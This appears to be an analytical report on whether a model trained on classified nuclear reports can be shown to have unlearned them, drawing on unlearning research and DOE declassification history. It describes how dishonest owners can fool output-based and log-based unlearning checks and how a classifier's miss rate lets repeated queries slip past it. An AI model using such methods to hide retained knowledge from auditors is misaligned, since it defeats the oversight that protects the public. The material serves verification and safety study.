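Facts invented by coin toss make a clean test because nobody can guess them. Many real secrets are different, because a capable model may be able to work some of them out from the public laws of physics. If the laboratory's treated model gives the correct classified value for a property of some metal, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model kept the value from the weapons reports or derived it from textbooks and journal articles.

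Under the born-secret doctrine, both answers may be Restricted Data, so even if DOE removed everything the model learned from the reports, the file might still reveal classified information.

### Secrets that people worked out for themselves

In spring 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only open literature. A third physicist later replaced one of them. They finished a design in about three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the experiment. One of the physicists recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them their weapon would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's.

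Livermore gave the physicists security clearances because any design they produced would be born classified. Frank later told officials that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that it had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. DOE still withholds the list of public works the team consulted. Anyone may read those works, but the list would show a bomb designer which ones to read.

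To avoid accidental hints, the organizers also required the team to communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, since the team might have learned from a raised eyebrow that it was on the right track. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment is good evidence that able people can derive a working design from public sources, but not that it is easy.

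A paper by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, is weaker evidence. In 1976 he described a bomb using public sources and, according to Lange in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a guess about one component. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave him an A, but later wrote that the sketch was too rough for anyone to say whether the bomb would explode. Accounts of the government's response conflict. Zhang and Henderson write in their Princeton CITP commentary that it classified the paper and made distributing it illegal, and Time also reports the classification. Lange mentions no such action, and by another account Dyson withdrew the paper himself and the government never seized it. The case is therefore a poor precedent for how DOE would treat a model.

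In February 1979 *The Progressive* sent DOE a draft of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb to check for technical accuracy. DOE replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, blocked publication that March. The judge found that some of the disputed information had already appeared in "scattered public sources", but that the article also contained vital concepts that had not.

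Warren gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing relevant information and asking the right questions or guessing correctly. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country avoid approaches that would fail. This reasoning would apply easily to a language model, but it comes from a preliminary ruling that binds no other court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal that October, and the magazine published the article in November, according to Parker's (2009) *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

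### Facts that a model assembles during training

A model can combine scattered hints during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) investigated whether developers can censor a fact by deleting the documents that state it. They fine-tuned a language model on the distances between well-known cities and one city identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that to answer other questions about it, although no training document had linked the code number to Paris.

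In similar experiments, a model trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and a model trained on input-output pairs could describe the function that linked them, both without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

The laboratory's cleared documents could have the same effect as the list of distances. Each might contain one harmless measurement, but together they could imply a classified relationship. Since the model may not write out any reasoning, a reviewer could not tell from its answer whether it had inferred the relationship from these documents or learned it from a weapons report.

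### Untraining and unlearning need different tests

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning. Perfect untraining would produce a model that matches one trained without the weapons reports, while perfect unlearning would produce a model that matches one trained without any document that conveys the same facts.

The choice of reference model determines which test to use. A membership inference test tries to detect whether a model trained on a particular document. If good tests find no sign that the model trained on any of the weapons reports, that is evidence of untraining but not of unlearning, because the model may have learned the same facts from other sources. Asking the model for the classified facts tests unlearning directly, but a correct answer does not prove that untraining failed.

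A weapons report can also affect a model's answers about other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure called cross-influence for the effect of example i on the answer to example j:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[a model trained with i answers j] − Pr[a model trained without i answers j]

Training a model on a report about one alloy might strongly affect its answers about a similar alloy. Untraining has to reverse that effect too, so testing the model only on sentences from the report would miss part of the report's influence.

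Methods designed for untraining may also be poor at unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which developers had found only some of the corrupted examples in their data, and untraining methods failed badly at removing the effect of the rest. The laboratory would be in the same position if it overlooked some of the documents that contain a secret.

Unlearning is also harder when a secret follows from ordinary physics. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, from their definition of unlearning because these may come from many different examples, with no natural set to remove. To stop a model from deriving a classified value, the laboratory might have to remove a lot of unclassified physics that its university partners need.

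Read literally, Part 1045 requires unlearning, because it covers any classified information the file contains or reveals, wherever that information came from. But if the company's original model is public and can already be used to derive a fact, withholding the laboratory's version does little to protect that fact. Untraining is the better measure of what a release would add. DOE could reasonably adopt it as a security standard, but would have to reconcile that with the rule's wording.

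### Measuring the difference

To find out what the reports have added, the laboratory can give the treated model and a comparison model, fine-tuned on the cleared documents only, the same questions and the same number of attempts. If the treated model answers a share c correctly and the comparison model a share b, the excess is c − b. The fraction

(c − b) / c

estimates how much of the treated model's success the comparison model cannot account for. This assumes that neither the reports nor the treatment made the model worse at deriving answers.

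The scores below are invented, with 1,000 questions in each group.

| Questions | Treated model | Comparison model | Excess | Share of correct answers unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified materials science | 81% | 80% | 1 point | 1% |
| Classified values that public sources imply | 62% | 61% | 1 point | 2% |
| Classified values found only in the reports | 9% | 4% | 5 points | 56% |

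The treated model answers 35.5% of all the classified questions correctly, but the comparison model, which never saw a report, answers 32.5%, so little of the treated model's score is evidence that unlearning failed. Most of the leak is in the last row, where the treated model's score is lowest.

In that row, the treated model gets 90 questions right and the comparison model gets 40. Suppose both get the same 30 questions right. That leaves 60 that only the treated model got right and 10 that only the comparison model did. If the models were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the treated model would occur less than once in a billion tests. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 6 to 1, and a result at least that favorable would occur by chance one time in 16, so a small test could miss the leak.

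The average also doesn't show how the leak is distributed. An excess of five points could mean that the model recalls 50 secrets perfectly, or that it guesses slightly better on all 1,000. To examine each fact separately, the laboratory could train several comparison models with different random seeds. If the reports left no trace, the chance that the treated model beats all n comparison models on a given question is 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. Across 1,000 questions, that would produce about 100 false alarms with nine comparison models and about one with 999. At the 17 chip-hours estimated earlier for each fine-tuning run, 999 models would take about 17,000 chip-hours, which is a lot of compute but far less than retraining from scratch.

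A score far below the comparison model's would be a warning too, because the gap could show which facts the laboratory had tried to remove. The laboratory should also compare how quickly both models relearn.

### Problems with the comparison

The test questions themselves can be classified, because asking for a certain property under certain conditions may reveal that weapons designers care about it. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) names subjects where secrets may occur, but warns that it does not show what is classified. The laboratory could draw questions from all these subjects to hide the sensitive ones among harmless ones. It would still need the classified answers to score the test, so cleared staff would have to run it on a classified network, and outside researchers could not check the result.

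The testers would also have to keep individual scores from the people building the comparison models, who could otherwise adjust the models toward the secret answers. Livermore's rule about written communication addressed the same problem, although a written score can reveal more than a facial expression.

Another problem is that the clean comparison model may itself produce classified statements. In the example, it gives the correct value for 61% of the classified questions in the second row, so it might count as Restricted Data. The company's original model might too. If DOE classified information that the company had generated privately, the Code of Federal Regulations would require a notice in the Federal Register. The notice could omit the details but would still suggest to readers that there was something to find.

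The baseline also rises as models improve. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A model that can prove such a result can probably also derive more from published physics than earlier models could.

Models working from public sources may take longer to rediscover secrets that depend on experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no prior exposure to the human method, achieved 15% of its gain despite running thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they had prior exposure to the method, so their results mix invention with recall. DOE would have the same difficulty separating invention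 from recall in a model trained on weapons reports.

Better models would move some facts from the last row of the table to the second. A secret that only the reports could supply in 2026 might be derivable from public sources in 2028. The laboratory therefore has to compare models of the same generation, and the result will go out of date. Old secrets lose value over time, which favors release, but a stronger model could also make more use of small traces in the old weights. If those traces made one line of research look slightly more promising, they could help the model avoid the blind alleys that Warren described. A small excess today may therefore understate what the weights could reveal later.

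### How confidence can confirm a public claim

The open literature on nuclear weapons contains correct and incorrect claims, and cleared staff may not say which are which. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) sets out this "no comment" policy. A comment is any activity that would help an uncleared person locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Staff may read and collect public articles, but they may not limit a collection to articles that contain secrets, because the selection would reveal which articles contain them.

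Refusing to answer a question can also reveal a secret. In training slides from the Department of Energy (2014), an official answers "no" when asked whether there are nuclear weapons in country x or country y, then "no comment" when asked about country z. The slides recommend declining to discuss weapon locations in general. A model that answered questions about most metals but refused to discuss one would make the same mistake.

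The *Progressive* case shows why official confirmation matters. In June 1979 the magazine asked the court to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports and left them on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and several publications had discussed the hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren refused, holding that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and dismissing the articles as speculation. He also quoted an earlier court's view that readers doubt uncertain sources but trust an official "in a position to know". But fighting the case also damaged secrecy, because the government formally agreed that one of the reports revealed what it had called the essential secret.

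The university partners would know that the laboratory's model had trained on weapons reports, so they would have reason to take the probabilities it assigns seriously, even though it lacks an official's authority and can be confidently wrong. Suppose the open literature gives five conflicting values for some quantity. The comparison model assigns each a probability of 20%, while the treated model assigns 32% to the correct value and 17% to each of the others. The treated model would still answer incorrectly 68% of the time, and a search of its answers for new facts would find nothing because all five values are already in print. But anyone with the weights can read the probabilities directly and see which value is most probable.

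This would be weak evidence if models that never saw the reports often favored one value just as strongly. A recipient could check this by training such models from the company's original weights, much as the laboratory would. DOE's test should therefore measure the probabilities the treated model assigns to competing public claims, as well as its answers. The model should pass only if its preferences among those claims fall within the range found in the comparison models.

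## Whether the absence of knowledge can be certified

If the treated model passes that test by relearning the secrets no faster than a comparison model, DOE would have good evidence that the model is clean. But a certificate would also have to cover questions the testers never asked. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect a secret that remained in the model.

### The statistics of a clean result

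The arithmetic is simplest for a set of questions. Suppose testers put 3,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and see no disclosures. If p is the true rate of disclosure per question, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. After n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n.

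At a disclosure rate of 0.1%, someone who asks 10,000 questions would get about ten disclosures. To be 95% confident that 10,000 questions have at most a 5% chance of producing even one, testers would need about 584,000 trials with no disclosures. To meet that standard for any large number of questions, they need about 58 times as many trials as the attacker will make, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can automate the questions.

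The calculation assumes independent trials, so 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions would not count as 3,000 trials. It also assumes that the graders recognize every disclosure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

A bigger problem is that an attacker does not pick questions at random. The model might reveal a measurement only when asked about a certain part number, which might appear in one question in a million. A random sample of 3,000 questions would have a 99.7% chance of missing that part number, but a foreign engineer who knew it could get the measurement on the first try. The 0.1% limit would still be correct for random questions, but it would not protect against the engineer.

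DOE could close part of this gap by testing the model on every fact in its classification guides. If the guides list 10,000 facts and the model has kept one, a random sample of 3,000 has a 70% chance of missing it. DOE could feasibly test all 10,000 facts, but not every prompt that might elicit each one.

### Experts who know the answers

Weapons experts would be more likely to think of the part number. They can also follow up on a vague answer and recognize a correct value. As a precedent for using them, Anthropic says that NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of its Claude models in a secure environment.

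If experts find nothing, however, no formula can convert that result into a probability that the knowledge is absent, because the result depends on their skill, patience and tools. DOE could measure how well they search by giving them a second model that is known to contain secrets, such as one with invented facts that a weak unlearning method has only suppressed. Experts who recover 90% of the planted facts would miss a similar real one about one time in ten. If they recover none, their failure to find anything in the laboratory's model is very weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

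### Membership inference

A membership inference test typically checks whether a model's error on a document is unusually low, which suggests that the model was trained on it. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random document from the forget set above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, while values near 0 or 1 mean the test separates the two groups well. In many evaluations, an AUC near 0.5 therefore counts as a sign of successful unlearning.

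In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) showed with two small language models that this can go wrong in both directions. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of them. A sound test should give about 0.5 for the second version, since it was never fine-tuned on those 200.

| Documents | Model | Comparison group | AUC after exact retraining |
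|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | Llama 3.2 1B | Benchmark's unseen abstracts | 0.47 |
| Scientific abstracts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Benchmark's unseen abstracts | 0.47 |
| Books | Llama 3.2 1B | Benchmark's unseen books | 0.12 |
| Books | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Benchmark's unseen books | 0.26 |
| Books | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Unused books from the same source | 0.52 |

When applied to books, the standard test would have wrongly failed two models that were trained without the books in question. This is probably because the benchmark's unseen books are of a different kind from the ones left out of training, so the test was partly detecting differences between the two collections. Gulati and Wunder tried changing the comparison group in one case, and it fixed the problem.

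The laboratory could easily make this mistake by comparing weapons reports with cleared documents, which differ from them in subject, age and style. It would need to compare them with similar weapons reports that the model had never trained on, so it should set some aside before training begins.

The opposite error is to mistake damage for forgetting. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of gradient ascent on the abstracts, and four gave an average AUC close to 0.5. But all four wrecked the model, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the documents it was meant to keep by a factor of at least 12. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each model to pass all three tests of membership, targeted forgetting and general performance. On the abstracts, three approximate methods failed at every setting tried, while exact retraining passed every time. This result may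 not hold for larger models.

A stricter test is to compare all of the unlearned model's output with that of a retrained model, but Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, points out that clean models can fail this test too, because two models trained on the same data with different batch sizes can differ enough to fail. Ribero's team at Google instead tests whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. In their experiments, which used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, only one approximate method passed. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it is a weak test for nuclear secrets, since a model could keep a few of them and still be closer to the retrained model.

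Another approach converts the success of an attack into a number that DOE could compare with a claimed guarantee. In the simplest case, a coin toss decides whether the auditor trains a model on a batch of text and then unlearns it, or leaves the batch out altogether. The auditor sees only the finished model and guesses which happened. If the guesses are right a share a of the time, then

ε ≥ ½ × ln(a / (1 − a))

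where ε is the gap that the definition of approximate unlearning allows between the unlearned model and a retrained one. If 95% of guesses are right, ε is at least 1.5. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, guess about many batches at once, which lets them establish much higher values. On image data and Shakespeare's text, the bounds were very small for two algorithms that come with proofs, but often above 50 for methods without them, such as gradient ascent. With ε at 50, a result could be more than a billion trillion times as likely with the data as without, so the guarantee would be worthless.

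These audits can only refute a claim. If half the guesses are right, the formula gives ε ≥ 0, which is true of both perfect unlearning and bad unlearning tested by a weak auditor. A stronger auditor sometimes detects the failure later. For example, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a dissertation on image classifiers, examined methods for forgetting a whole category of images. A new attack, which looked at the probabilities the classifier gave to similar categories, exposed leaks that earlier tests had missed.

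Making a model easier to audit can also make it leak information about what was removed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes widening the measurable gap between forgotten and retained data so that an auditor can confirm the deletion, then hiding the gap from ordinary users when the model generates answers. That could work for a company that keeps its weights private. But the laboratory's partners would have the weights, so they could skip the step that hides the gap and might learn what the laboratory had removed.

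### Looking inside the model

All these tests rely on a model's output, which a dishonest owner can alter without removing the underlying knowledge. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that deceived output-based checks about 97% of the time. The paper proposes comparing the internal activations of the original and unlearned models instead. This method judged honest cases correctly 95–99% of the time and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive ones.

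DOE can prevent the crudest deception by testing the exact file it would release, on its own computers, with no other software between the model and the testers. Probing the activations is still worthwhile because it can reveal knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers. But a probe detects only the kind of trace it was designed to detect. For example, probes of RMU-treated models found almost nothing, yet retraining later restored most of the knowledge.

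Interpretability tools try to work out what the parts of a network do. NIST's (2025) guide to attacks on AI systems lists them among the proposed ways to find hidden backdoors. They are useful for catching failed removals, as when researchers found that neurons were only suppressing answers the model seemed to have forgotten. Certifying that knowledge is absent would require a complete account of the weights. If the tools explained 99% of a model with eight billion parameters, the other 80 million could still hold about 36 megabytes at an estimated 3.6 bits each, enough for more than 10,000 pages of text.

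### Same weights, different history

A reviewer who cannot rule out secrets by examining the weights may also be unable to tell from them what the model trained on. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this is impossible because different data can lead to the same weights.

The argument rests on how training averages over a batch. In a model with a single weight, a batch of three pages might push the weight by 1, 3 and 5. Training moves the weight by their average, 3. If the page with a push of 5 comes from a weapons report, the owner could replace the batch with three cleared pages whose pushes are 2, 3 and 4. These also average 3, so the weight ends up at the same value. If the owner can do this for every step that used the report, the finished model could have come from training without it.

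Matching billions of weights at once is much harder. Thudi and colleagues prove that replacement data can produce weights arbitrarily close to the real ones if the owner can choose large enough batches and draw unlimited data. They experimented with a small network that reads handwritten digits, searching random batches of 1,000 images for ones that would imitate a given training step. The resulting weights were a distance of about 0.000001 from the real ones. They did not test a language model.

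"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only claim about unlearning an auditor can check is that the owner used a particular algorithm. Certifying that a model has unlearned its data therefore requires an algorithm known to remove the data's effect and evidence that the owner ran it correctly. The unlearning methods that are practical for large language models are not known to remove that effect, so even perfect records of running one would not be enough.

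One good reason not to treat a file's history as the whole question is that Part 1045 is concerned with what the file contains or reveals, and two identical files reveal the same things whatever their history. But a forged history does not show that the weights are harmless, because whoever picked the substitute pages had the secret report when choosing them.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dishonest model owner can pass an inspection without removing what the model learned from deleted data. The owner retrains the model using only permitted data, but at each step picks examples that push the weights in nearly the same direction as the deleted ones would have. An inspector can repeat every step and get the same result, yet the model keeps information from the deleted data. DOE's rule on compilations addresses a similar danger,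 that unclassified items can reveal classified information when combined.

Choosing among batches can convey only a limited amount of information, as with engineers choosing among candidate models. Picking the best of 1,024 batches conveys at most 10 bits per step, or a million bits (about 40 pages of text) over 100,000 steps. A real attack would probably convey far less, but 40 pages of weapons data would be a serious leak.

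### Proofs of training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to document training so that a developer could prove ownership of a stolen model. The developer keeps a log of intermediate weights and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps. A thief who has only the final weights would struggle to invent such a log. Thudi and colleagues note that an owner who claims to have unlearned data can forge a log more easily, because the owner already has the genuine one and only needs to alter the steps that used that data.

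Altered training logs may be easier to catch than some researchers feared. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so verifiers usually allow a small error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured that error and found that existing forgeries often leave discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger. They add that a verifier with the original hardware and software could require an exact match. DOE could do this because the laboratory would still have its computers. But an exact match would not expose the owner in Zhang and colleagues' attack, who doesn't need to forge anything.

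The remedy for that attack is to take away the owner's choice of batches. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a method for committing, before training starts, to the random seed number that determines the order of the data. The paper also uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recent training data unusually well, which helps a verifier detect whether a given example was included. Its checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proofs that withstand a determined cheat as an unsolved problem.

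Most of this research assumes that the owner is dishonest and controls everything. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes the owner can change the data, edit the logs and adjust the final model to pass the checks. DOE is in a much stronger position because the laboratory works for it. If a model is rebuilt from the company's original weights, DOE's own staff could run the training themselves with those weights, the documents they had cleared and a random seed they had drawn, so DOE would not need a proof. This would take no more computing than the rebuild itself, which is 17 chip-hours in the earlier example.

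A certificate based on this procedure would be strong evidence, but only that the model was trained on these documents and no others. It would not cover a report misfiled among them, or a secret that the model could work out from public physics. It would also depend on the company having described its weights accurately. Repeating the 500,000 chip-hours of pretraining would be expensive for DOE, so a proof of training from the company would be most useful for checking that description.

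### The nuclear classifier

NNSA's joint work with Anthropic is the closest thing to an official test of a commercial model on nuclear topics. After the year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations, and now runs the classifier on some of Claude's traffic.

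In preliminary tests on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, flagging none would be compatible with a true error rate on such prompts of up to 3%, and Anthropic did see some false alarms in real use, when people discussed news from the Middle East. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons queries, and at that rate a person who made 20 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past it.

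These figures measure how well the classifier recognizes a topic, so they are not evidence of what Claude knows. The classifier would score the same if the model behind it had no nuclear knowledge. Using the classifier also doesn't change the model's weights, so it could not help the laboratory get its file declassified.

The project is still a useful precedent for DOE because it shows that cleared government staff can test a company's model against secrets the company is not allowed to see, then pass on something useful at a lower classification.

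### No accepted standard

Agencies have standards for wiping a disk, but there appears to be no public standard for certifying that a model has unlearned something. An intelligence agency could have a classified one. According to NIST's guide, exact unlearning offers stronger privacy than approximate unlearning. The NIST glossary entry *Machine Unlearning* defines the term as selectively removing the influence of specific training data, for instance to remove unwanted knowledge, but it sets no test or pass mark.

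Broader work on standards is at an early stage. NIST's planned standard for testing AI systems in general was only an outline when public comments closed in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international standards project registered in February 2026, will give guidance on removing identities from the data used in machine learning, but not on cleaning a model that has already trained on that data.

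DOE would therefore have to write its own standard, which would need at least five things:

1. A definition of what must be gone. NIST's wording covers both the influence of particular documents and unwanted knowledge in general, and DOE would have to choose between them.
2. A threat model, which sets out what the attacker has and can do. For a public release, it should assume a foreign government with the full weights, some related weapons documents and decades to work on them.
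3. A threshold, such as the largest acceptable advantage over comparison models for each type of secret, and the confidence required. DOE should fix it before anyone sees the results. Gulati and Wunder did this with their range of 0.45 to 0.55 for the AUC, but they call it an engineering tolerance, and DOE would need a reason for its number that relates to the harm a leak could do.
4. A classified test set that the people treating the model never see, because they could otherwise train the model to pass it. Each score they receive tells them a little about the questions, so DOE would have to replace the questions from time to time.
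5. An independent examiner with security clearances, the weights, the training records and enough computing power to attempt retraining. NNSA has the most relevant experience, but it also runs the weapons program that wants to use such models, so another part of DOE should make the final judgment. To check the examiner's own skill, DOE could mix in models that are known to contain secrets, without revealing which ones they are.

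## What redacted documents and wiped storage media show

DOE could draw on existing practice to write its standard. It already releases redacted versions of classified reports and disposes of drives that held nuclear secrets, and in both cases officials have to decide when a secret is gone. The government keeps releasing documents even though reviewers make mistakes, so the laboratory could fairly ask why its weights should meet a stricter test.

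### How a secret report becomes a public one

A DOE reviewer compares the report line by line with the current guides and identifies everything that is still classified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE also consults other agencies where necessary, and only people with declassification authority may decide which nuclear portions must be removed. DOE then releases the rest. If the whole report is now unclassified, the person who declassifies it draws a line through the old markings, leaving them legible, and adds the date, the name of whoever made the decision and the guide that justified it.

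The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) is redacted. Its cover has a stamp with spaces for two reviews. The word "DELETED" replaces details of the file collections in which reviewers had found secrets, presumably so that nobody could use the report to look for surviving copies.

Readers can usually see where text has been redacted and how much is missing. An author can avoid this by putting the secrets in a classified addendum, so that the public part is complete without them.

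### What the audits of public records found

In the 1990s, government agencies declassified large collections of old records under an executive order, and their reviewers missed some of the nuclear information in them. Congress responded in 1998 with the Kyl-Lott amendments. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* still requires agencies to check such records page by page before declassifying them, unless they are "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets.

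DOE also sent reviewers to the National Archives to examine records that were already public. In its first report to Congress, the Department of Energy (1999) said it had audited about 948,000 pages and found wrongly released documents totaling about 14,890 pages. That figure appears to include the harmless pages of each document. The later figures below count only pages that contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data.

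| Records examined | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfilm, early 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 1 in 288,000 |
| Batch reported in August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| Batch reported in May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Everything from 1999 to August 2006 | 204 million | 6,640 | 1 in 31,000 |

The microfilm result comes from the Department of Energy (DOE). *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) noted that it was the lowest error rate DOE had ever reported. But secrets were more than 400 times as common in the next batch (Aftergood, 2006, *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*), probably because the collections differed in how much nuclear information they held. A low average therefore doesn't reliably predict the risk in any one collection, just as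 a low average rate of memorization doesn't reliably predict whether a model can recite a particular book.

These failures were largely procedural. Of the 515 documents in the 2007 batch, 307 had incorrect markings, which the Department of Energy (DOE) thought might have contributed to their release. Other agencies had declassified the documents, and DOE found that training those agencies' reviewers reduced the errors. In one quarter, DOE rechecked more than 1.66 million newly declassified pages and found three documents with nuclear secrets, all before release. It found 315 such documents in the other records examined for the same report, which totaled about 1.36 million pages.

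Incorrect markings would matter if the laboratory rebuilt its model from cleared documents, because it would rely on markings to sort them. The audits also suggest that a second check is affordable. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) puts the total cost of the reviews at $22 million, which is about 11 cents a page, or roughly $3,300 for each page withdrawn. At 11 cents a page, screening the 750,000 pages of classified reports in the earlier example would cost a little over $80,000. Extracting their unclassified passages would cost much more, because the archive reviewers only had to spot an occasional secret, while many pages of a weapons report may contain several.

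There is little evidence that the released secrets caused harm. In 1999 DOE had compelling evidence of only one case in which a researcher had obtained and used them, and it concerned the deployment of nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. Most of the pages withdrawn by 2006 were Formerly Restricted Data, such as old weapon numbers and locations. But some of the 2007 documents contained design information from the 1950s and 1960s, which DOE considered most useful to a country building its first weapon. A foreign government that found such information would have no reason to announce it.

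### The report on the open shelves

The Los Alamos library case, which came up in the *Progressive* lawsuit, shows that hurried reviewers can release sensitive documents. From 1971 to 1976, a large program declassified nearly 1.5 million documents. The program took many shortcuts, and some reviewers lacked classification expertise or did not understand the subject, according to GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a summary of an investigation by Congress's auditors. One very sensitive document was available to the public from July 1975 until May 1979.

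GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) adds that simple clerical errors contributed to the mistaken declassifications. Reviewers who rechecked one group of documents found that about 6% should have stayed classified. An expert who took part in the review called the release of one document the most serious breach of security since the Second World War.

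Nobody knows whether the mistake helped another country. No harm is known, but that is partly because the library kept no record of who read or copied the document. Judge Warren examined sworn statements about access to the two reports at issue in the lawsuit and could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had obtained the vital data.

The 6% error rate is more relevant to the laboratory than the 1 in 31,000 from the National Archives. Most archive pages had never contained a nuclear secret, so even a careless reviewer would have been right about nearly all of them. The laboratory's model, however, was trained on decades of weapons reports. DOE should judge any method of removing secrets from the model by the share that remain, because a model that reveals secrets in few of its answers could still retain a large share of them.

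### Errors of judgment

Reviewers can also follow the correct process and still make a questionable decision. In *Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?*, Wellerstein (2024), a historian of nuclear secrecy, examined an image that Sandia had used to promote its simulation software and that looked to him like a cutaway of a thermonuclear warhead. The image appeared in at least half a dozen conference presentations from about 2007 onward, including one in Luxembourg. DOE's approved public drawing of such a weapon is far less detailed.

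This may not have been a failure. Wellerstein thinks it more plausible that reviewers considered the image harmless, and extremely unlikely that they repeatedly overlooked it. The image might show a stand-in shape, designed to test software without revealing a real weapon. A 2014 article on Sandia's computing described a similar image as "intentionally simplified" in a caption. If reviewers made a mistake, it was judging such a suggestive image safe to publish. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because officials are not allowed to comment on whether the image is accurate.

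Reviewers also make the opposite error of removing information that is already public. In 2006 Burr showed that reviewers had blacked out Cold War missile numbers in charts that the Secretary of Defense had published in 1971. After an appeal, the Pentagon released the charts in full. Burr also found a 1974 briefing paper by Henry Kissinger that the government had released with its weapon numbers in 1999 and without them in 2006. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which numbers a reviewer wanted to hide.

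Readers can sometimes recover deleted text even without a second copy of the document. Wellerstein (2026), in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*, restored the deletions in a 1949 report by finding the missing words in a 1995 history and the transcript of a closed congressional session. Wellerstein then found a reproduction of the original, with the same deletions, and checked that the words fitted the spaces. None of the restored details would help anyone build a modern weapon. But each reviewer had controlled only one copy of the information, so one less careful release was enough to reveal it.

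### Secrets that survive in the format

A redaction can fail even if the reviewer identifies every secret correctly. In 2021 a Reddit user pointed out an example in a 1999 Los Alamos report on the nuclear stockpile. Somebody had covered the classified parts with white paper and photocopied the pages, but the copier had picked up faint traces through the paper. *How not to redact a warhead* (Wellerstein, 2021) shows that adjusting the contrast of the scan revealed much of the hidden text and some drawings.

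Some people redact a PDF by drawing a black box over the text, which leaves the text in the file. Proper redaction software deletes the text, but what remains may still reveal it. In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), Maxwell Bland, Anushya Iyer and Kirill Levchenko examined 11 popular redaction tools and found that they leaked information about the hidden text. A PDF can store each character's position precisely, and the positions of the remaining characters may depend on the widths of the deleted ones. The researchers compared these positions with lists of names and identified the hidden text in hundreds of real redactions, some in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act.

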